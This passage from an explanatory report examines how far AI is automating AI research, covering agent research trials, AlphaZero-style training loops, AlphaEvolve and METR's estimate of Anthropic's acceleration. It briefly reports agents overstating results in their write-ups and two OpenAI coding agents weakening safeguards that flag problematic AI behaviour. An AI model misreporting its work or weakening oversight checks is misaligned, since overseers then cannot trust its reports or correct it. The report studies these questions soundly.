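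These figures help interpret OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached the first goal. By its definition, an intern still needs people to direct it but can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

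That definition sets no success rate and leaves the choice of task to people. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) sensibly treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI had met the goal as it defined it, but the definition doesn't require agents to learn to choose research questions, as a human intern who needed this much supervision would be doing.

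### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Autoresearch, the program that Lütke ran overnight at Shopify, reduces retraining to a small loop whose rules are all written down. Karpathy's published version has three main files. The first contains a small language model's design, training procedure and settings, and it is the only file the agent may edit. The second prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the third, which contains the agent's instructions.

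The agent makes a change and trains the model for five minutes. The program then measures how well the model predicts text that it didn't train on. If the prediction error is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the earlier code and tries something else. Every experiment has the same time limit, so the agent can't keep a change just because the model trained for longer. The limit also means that the loop favours changes that improve predictions within five minutes on a particular chip.

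In a longer run on one of his own projects, Karpathy let an agent carry out about 700 experiments over two days. The agent kept about 20 changes, many of them to settings he had tuned by hand. When he applied them all to a larger model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each change saved a little over half a per cent on average.

Some of the 20 changes the loop kept may have been luck. A loop that tried 700 worthless changes would still keep about six by chance. The retest on a larger model is better evidence than the number of changes kept.

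The process wasn't recursive because, as at Shopify, the improved model never took over the agent's job. Karpathy had also chosen the direction, data and evaluation in advance, which left the agent a search with a clear score, the kind agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues list a similar project by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents searching for faster ways to train a GPT-2-level model reportedly beat the human record they started from.

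### Research without a fixed score

Researchers often have to decide what to measure before they have a score to improve. Owen and Bye, at the research group Epoch AI, tested something closer to this in October 2026. They asked AI models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method that the models had never seen. That method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

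The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a serious fault if a researcher delegates a whole project and reads only the report.

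The comparison sets a high bar for the AI. The researchers behind the human method published it because it worked, and other people who tried to improve the same kind of training presumably failed. A fairer test would give several human teams the same problem and budget, and count their failures too. The 2% may also be a poor measure of what Anthropic's best models can do, because, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

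In July, Kirgis and colleagues looked at whole research projects. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. One was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is getting a different kind of data from what it was built for. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments and full web access. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

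The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Humans only fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few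 failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer gave feedback on the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended accepting either paper. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A reliable AI reviewer might help train better research agents, as tests help train better AI programmers. These two projects don't show whether this reviewer is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

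Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, other ways of grading such work have worse problems. AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one of three that the company Sakana submitted to a conference workshop, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other.

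### What newer models have changed

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, which partly answers the objection that better models have already overtaken the ones in these tests. The new agent found real data to work with, whereas the earlier one had mostly used artificial data, but its paper again contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly.

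Epoch AI also tested two newer models on its task, and they did better but didn't fully solve it. These models already had information about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

The reply is clearly right on one point. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents fail to learn from setbacks, citing an experiment in which models took notes on a complex board game but didn't improve after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models (two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) improved substantially over ten games. METR's researchers have had trouble keeping up with such changes. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

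Research judgement seems to have improved less. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Graded against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI and doesn't train large models, so this is indirect evidence about retraining. But Kirgis and colleagues saw something close to this reliance on first attempts in models from earlier in the year. The older tests can't show how good the newest models are at research, but those models may still have the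 old weaknesses despite their higher benchmark scores.

### How much of the choosing AI does

Retraining is the only one of the four processes that can change every part of the next model. Developers can give a successor a new design, new data, a new training program and a new scaffold, and judge it by new tests. Retraining therefore offers the most ways in which one gain could make the next one much larger.

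It is less clear whether this counts as *self*-improvement, because the laboratory makes the changes and AI is only part of the laboratory. Suppose a successor's recipe contains 20 new ideas. AI agents wrote the code for 18 of them and proposed three, and people approved all 20. Someone could truthfully report that AI did 90% of the work, 15% of the inventing or none of the deciding. Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development is closest to the first measure, since Claude can lead a task that a person chose.

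The two rejected papers are evidence against giving coding most of the credit, even though an idea is worth nothing until somebody makes it work. The agents did nearly all the work on them but achieved very little because they chose badly what to do next. Autoresearch supports giving coding more credit, since its agent found about 20 improvements by trying 700 things, even though most of its choices were wrong. When an experiment takes five minutes, a laboratory can make up for poor judgement by trying more. When it can run only nine tests a week, bad choices do more harm, and the person or system that makes them has much more influence on the successor. AI's share of the choosing could therefore grow either because its judgement improves or because laboratories can run more experiments.

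There are signs that AI's role in training new models has begun to grow. In interviews with OpenAI, its researchers credited people with the ideas discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the main training of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI, which reports the interviews, says researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. "Helped generate" could mean anything from a useful remark to a complete method, and the interviews covered only a sample of ideas. Even so, helping to generate key insights is a larger role than debugging a training run, which early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did.

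Formal approval can also be misleading about who is in charge. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. If an agent makes a change that nobody notices, it won't appear in a list of approved changes. Someone who approves a hundred results a day may also be deciding very little, even if they can reject any of them.

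The share of decisions that AI makes matters for control of AI development, but it matters much less for whether improvements compound, because automation and acceleration can each occur without the other.

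## When one process feeds another

Retrying by itself helps an agent only with its current task. Training needs successful examples, which a model rarely produces in a single attempt at a hard task. A laboratory can combine the two by letting agents work on hard tasks for a long time, using a checker to select the successful attempts, and training the model on them. The retrained model then starts the next round more capable.

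Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in 1% of attempts and a harder kind in 0.01%. With 300 attempts per problem and a perfect checker, it will solve about 95% of the first kind but only 3% of the second. If training on these solutions raises the success rate on the harder kind to 1%, the same 300 attempts will solve about 95% of those too. Without the training, that would take about 30,000 attempts per problem. The loop works only if training on solved problems improves performance on harder ones, and researchers still dispute how often it does.

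### AlphaZero

The clearest case of this loop is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017. Its rounds are easiest to see in its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
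2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations. The move it settles on is usually much stronger than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner of each.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
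5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and plays the next 25,000 games.

The search alone would be an agentic workflow. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search can plan strong moves from one position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions. The network's learning does carry over, and a better network makes the next search stronger, which the paper calls "a cycle of mutual improvement". *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) had already described the general method, under the name Expert Iteration, and applied it to the board game Hex.

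AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It played 4.9 million games in those three days, or about 200 batches of 25,000, with one batch every 22 minutes.

AlphaZero dropped the 400-game test and updated a single network continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Four hours is a little misleading as a measure of effort, because 5,000 specialised chips were producing the training games.

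AlphaGo Zero's training was recursive, since each improved network helped produce the training data for the next. But the gains seem to have slowed. AlphaGo Zero took a day and a half to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had an Elo rating of 3,739. In a separate run, AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and finished only 1,446 points above that rating. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The comparison between the two runs is rough because the longer one used a larger network.

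The loop also stayed inside one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Skill at Go doesn't help a network write a better training program. People wrote the training program, and it didn't change throughout.

### What language models lack by comparison

AlphaZero had a perfect copy of the rules. It used them to work out what each move would lead to and to decide who had won, and they stayed just as reliable as it improved. A coding agent has tests, which miss some faults. An agent writing a research plan usually has neither a reliable way to look ahead nor a final score.

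Self-play also gave AlphaZero an endless supply of suitably difficult problems. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so the games got harder as it improved, and even its earliest games gave it a result to learn from. A language model, by contrast, needs someone to keep finding tasks that it passes only some of the time.

Finally, AlphaZero's search reliably improved on the network's first choice of move, but more work by a language model doesn't always improve its answer, as the self-correction experiments showed.

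Formal mathematics comes closest to a game, because a proof checker can serve as the rules. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs in Lean, the language OpenAI later used for its Navier–Stokes proof. Even a perfect checker doesn't supply problems to practise on, and Nature Asia reports that the system automatically translated 80 million statements into formal language to have enough. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

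### Coding agents that train on their own runs

*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to agents working at a computer terminal. It ran one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, in three scaffolds on 2,929 tasks. The first was plain. The second made the model work through explicit stages and checked each one. The third tested the result whenever the model marked a task finished and made it continue if the test failed, for up to three hours. Of 14,598 attempts, 2,001 succeeded, covering 759 tasks.

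A successful run contains habits that make sense only in its own scaffold, such as commands that record which stage the agent has reached. The researchers therefore had the model turn each success into a set of instructions and check them for leaked answers. The model then tried the task again in the plain scaffold with those instructions. The researchers kept the runs that passed, removed the instructions and trained the model on what remained. Because each success could produce several new runs, they ended up with 11,094.

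The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version solved at least once in three attempts, all in the plain scaffold.

| Test | Original model | Trained on the original successes | Trained on the rewritten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| The researchers' own hard tasks | 39.0 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| The researchers' software tasks | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

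Training on the original successes made the model slightly worse at Terminal-Bench 2, so keeping only the successes isn't always enough to improve a model. The rewritten set was more than five times as large, so these figures don't separate the benefit of cleaner examples from the benefit of more examples.

The same model did all the work, including the rewriting, so it wasn't learning from a stronger model. But "recursive" in the title refers to the repeated revision of the instructions. The results cover only one pass through the larger loop, so they don't show whether a second pass would gain more or less than the first.

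In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran their training loop for three rounds and also addressed the shortage of suitable tasks. After each round, a language model summarised where their coding agent kept failing and which repairs had worked. The agent's own model then used the summaries to write new bug-fixing tasks in real software projects, and programs checked that each task had a solution. The model trained on 12,000 tasks per round, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 50.4%, an average of 2.6 points per round. A rival method with the same number of training tasks ended 3.4 points lower. However, the summaries came from an outside model three times as large as the one being trained.

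Tests remain a weak point in all such loops. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a final pass or fail doesn't show which steps helped. If an agent runs ten useless commands before fixing a bug, training on the whole run will encourage those commands too. In the paper, training on 1,800 runs chosen for both their outcome and the quality of their steps raised success by up to 10.8 points over choosing by outcome alone, and made the agents about 15% cheaper to run.

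People can also supply the tasks and the feedback by using the product. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, turns its users' sessions with its coding agent into a training signal and produces a new version of the model every five hours.

### AlphaEvolve and cheaper training

An agentic workflow can also help train the next model by improving the training code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person sets up AlphaEvolve with instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the program. The evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best ones go into later prompts for the models to change further.

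Google used AlphaEvolve on a kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. The chip has to split each multiplication into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5.3% of the original training time. Running it 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23), and 18.7% of 5.3% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5.3%.

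How much is 1% compared with ordinary progress? Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The same training now takes 0.99 times as much computing, so efficiency has risen by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.0101. The number of days, d, that ordinary progress would need for this is given by

3^(d/365) = 1/0.99

d = 365 × ln(1.0101) ÷ ln(3) = 365 × 0.01005 ÷ 1.0986 ≈ 3.3

So the new kernel's gain equaled a little over three days of normal progress. Assuming a different rate of efficiency growth doesn't change this estimate much. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold improvement from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, which would make it four days. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, it would be two days.

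The three days are also a one-time gain, because the kernel doesn't get faster again next month. Tripling efficiency in a year would take about 109 separate savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve has found other savings, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, although much of that power has nothing to do with AI research. The time saved for engineers may matter more in the long run, since optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automatic experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the system was a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips, and that it had taken two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

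The kernel contributes to a loop only if the saving in training leads to a better Gemini, and the better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. AlphaEvolve does contribute to its own improvement, but the kernel's part in that is tiny. With the core-loop strength of 0.25 from the earlier example, the 1% saving would raise the rate of improvement by 0.25%, and only after months, because Google has to train a new Gemini first.

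### When a new model absorbs the scaffold

Joining two processes can also erase the gain from one of them. Suppose a scaffold reminds a model to run the tests before it finishes, which raises its score from 50% to 65%. Developers then train a successor on the successful runs, which learns to run the tests without a reminder.

| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 65% |
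| New model | 65% | 66% |

The scaffold added 15 points to the old model's score but adds only one to the new model's. The code is still there, so the change has persisted, but most of the gain now comes from the new model's weights. This usually benefits the developers, who can delete the reminder and save its cost, but anyone who adds the 15 points to the new model's score counts most of the gain twice.

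AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version of AlphaGo, used search and 176 graphics processors, and was rated 3,144. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing its first choice every time. It was rated 3,055, which means it should win more than a third of its games against the older program. Training had put nearly as much skill into the network's weights as the older program got from its network and search together.

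Yet AlphaGo Zero still benefited from search, which raised its rating to 5,185, 2,130 points above its network alone. A search that starts from better guesses can find better moves, so its advantage doesn't run out the way a reminder's does. Scaffolds for language models probably include both kinds. Li and colleagues deliberately attempted absorption by training their model to do in a plain scaffold what had previously needed special ones. ELITE, however, changed only the scaffold of an agent running on the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and raised its score by more than 11 points.

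### Why separate gains don't add up

The three scaffolds in the terminal experiment solved 565, 512 and 461 tasks. Those numbers add up to 1,538, but only 759 were different tasks, because 308 were solved by all three scaffolds and another 163 by two. That is still 194 more than the best scaffold solved alone. Part of that gain may come from retries, since using three scaffolds meant about three times as many attempts.

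People can also count the same gain twice. If developers train the next model on runs from a better scaffold, the model's higher score already includes some of the scaffold's contribution. Likewise, if the figure for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency covers Google's models, it already includes AlphaEvolve's 1%.

Sometimes two changes together help more than the sum of their separate gains. A larger supply of attempts and a good checker can together produce thousands of training examples, even though more attempts are of little use with a bad checker and a good checker is of little use if nothing passes it. The only way to find out whether two changes combine this way is to take four measurements, as in the table above: with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

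### How to audit a joined loop

A claim that one process feeds another may describe several links, with good evidence for only some of them. Four steps help find the gaps:

1. **Draw the links.** Write down each one as "this improves that", with the measured size of the effect if there is one. "AI speeds up AI" is too short. The kernel's loop runs from Gemini to AlphaEvolve, to the kernel, to the cost of training, to the next Gemini.
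2. **Find the slowest link.** If collecting runs takes a day, training a week and the decision to release three months, collecting the runs instantly would save one day in about a hundred.
3. **Find the weakest link.** Strengths multiply along a loop, so a single link near zero cancels the others, however impressive they are.
4. **Ask whether the last link returns to the first.** The thing that improved has to do the next round's work, or help do it.

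The last step rules out some projects that look like loops. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on runs that two other models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, produced. The process uses agents, tests and training in the same order as the terminal experiment, but improving the new agent doesn't change the two models that produced its training data, so repeating the process would start from the same two models.

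| Case | Slowest link | Weakest link | Does it return to the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Probably playing the games | From skill at Go to anything else | Yes, within Go |
| Li and colleagues | Probably collecting and rewriting the runs | Finding a first success: 2,170 tasks had none | It can, but the results cover one round |
| *SWE-Master* | Not needed for the verdict | From the student back to the teachers | No |
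| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Training the next Gemini | From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time | Yes, after months and very weakly |

A developer could turn the *SWE-Master* chain into a loop by letting the student produce the next set of runs. The next round might be worse if the student is still weaker than its teachers. A chain with strong teachers can therefore outperform a real loop for several rounds, and a rising score alone isn't enough to tell which one is in use.

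## Measuring whether AI research is speeding itself up

Nobody can run a swap test on a whole AI company, so evidence about the loop that runs through retraining comes from the company's code, its staff's opinions and its models' test scores. The five most common measures, from weakest evidence to strongest, are the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer merges, staff estimates of how much AI helps, controlled trials, and the trend in what new models can do.

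### From lines of code to model capabilities

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. That share doesn't measure how much AI has sped up research. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 while Claude writes the other 80, and checking Claude's work takes all the time saved. AI's share of the code has risen from zero to 80%, but the engineer gets no more done. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop rising even if research keeps speeding up.

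Code merged per engineer is a measure of output, and at Anthropic it rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company's own *When AI Builds Itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Even eight times as much useful code wouldn't make research eight times as fast. If coding took up half of a project, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

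Anthropic also has a test closer to the self-improvement loop, in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The models are clearly getting better at work that contributes to the loop. But making one program much faster may speed up training as a whole only slightly, as AlphaEvolve's kernel showed.

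Staff estimates cover more of the work than measures of code do. In April, Anthropic's researchers estimated that they got about four times as much done with Claude as they would have without it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of technical workers, published in May, in which the estimate was 1.4 to 2 times. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

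The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. An engineer might finish the same task in a quarter of the time, or produce four times as much work, including work that wasn't worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't correspond to any particular notion of uplift. A rise in such estimates over time is more informative than their level, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out.

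A controlled trial avoids the problem by randomly choosing which tasks may be done with AI and comparing the results with those of tasks done without it. An influential 2025 trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, but it used models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Such a trial also compares AI with no AI, whereas the strength of the loop depends on how much more researchers get done with a slightly better model. A laboratory could measure that by giving half its researchers the newest model and the other half the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues list results from such a trial among the data they would most like to have.

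The trend in capabilities measures what the research produces. The usual scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A method from exam design estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

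The estimated speedup can depend heavily on where the two trend lines meet. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's models. If the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, changes the rise to 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

Even a real acceleration in AI progress may not be caused by AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Scores for these models have risen two to three times as fast as those for other models. A new training method can speed up progress in this way even if people develop and apply it without AI's help.

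### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

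METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

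AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. The estimate doesn't show that the models are improving twice as fast at choosing a research question or judging an ambiguous result.

The estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the trend, could still explain the results for public models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

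When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. It also suggests that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the pace is 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced its start in late 2025.

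The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

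This explanation could also account for the 1.4, because a baseline that includes OpenAI's models already contains the company's acceleration. The trend for several companies combined can differ from the trend for each, as it did with revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share grew.

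METR may have had good grounds for attributing Anthropic's faster progress to AI rather than to a late change in training, but readers can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is reasonably good, but the evidence that AI was the main cause is much weaker.

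### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The cause of a speedup matters for Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

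In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" in the private version that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

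METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

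The disagreement is partly about the gap between 1.9 and 2, and partly about what has to double. If AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures fall short, because they put AI's contribution at a pace of about 1.7 times the baseline. If the overall pace has to double and AI is a plausible main reason, "about twice" is enough. Cotra's summary supports the second reading, because it requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. The baseline is also debatable. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, but METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when engineers had already been using coding agents for months.

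A measurement that could reasonably be 1.3 or 3 can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed 2. The company may act very late if it waits for proof, but if it acts as soon as crossing is plausible, by METR's account it should have acted on the July models.

### The strength of the loop

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is. Whether progress can keep accelerating without more staff and chips depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three numbers:

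return to research × research gain per index point × index points from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort, which includes people and experimental compute, both tripled every year. The return is therefore ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

For the last number, they compared models' index scores with their training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Assuming better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, tripling algorithmic efficiency would add about 7 points.

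The middle number, *x*, is the hardest to measure. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

The economists then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If the uplift then rose to four times, a figure the economists consider very likely too high, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. That 9% gain per point is well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken an uplift of roughly ten to twelve times over the same 16 points.

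The threshold is uncertain because the growth of algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. The table uses four of the growth estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite and keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
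| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. That would lower the return and raise the threshold. The economists' conclusion that the loop was still too weak is a reasonable central estimate, but changing one disputed number could reverse it.

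### Twice as fast without running away

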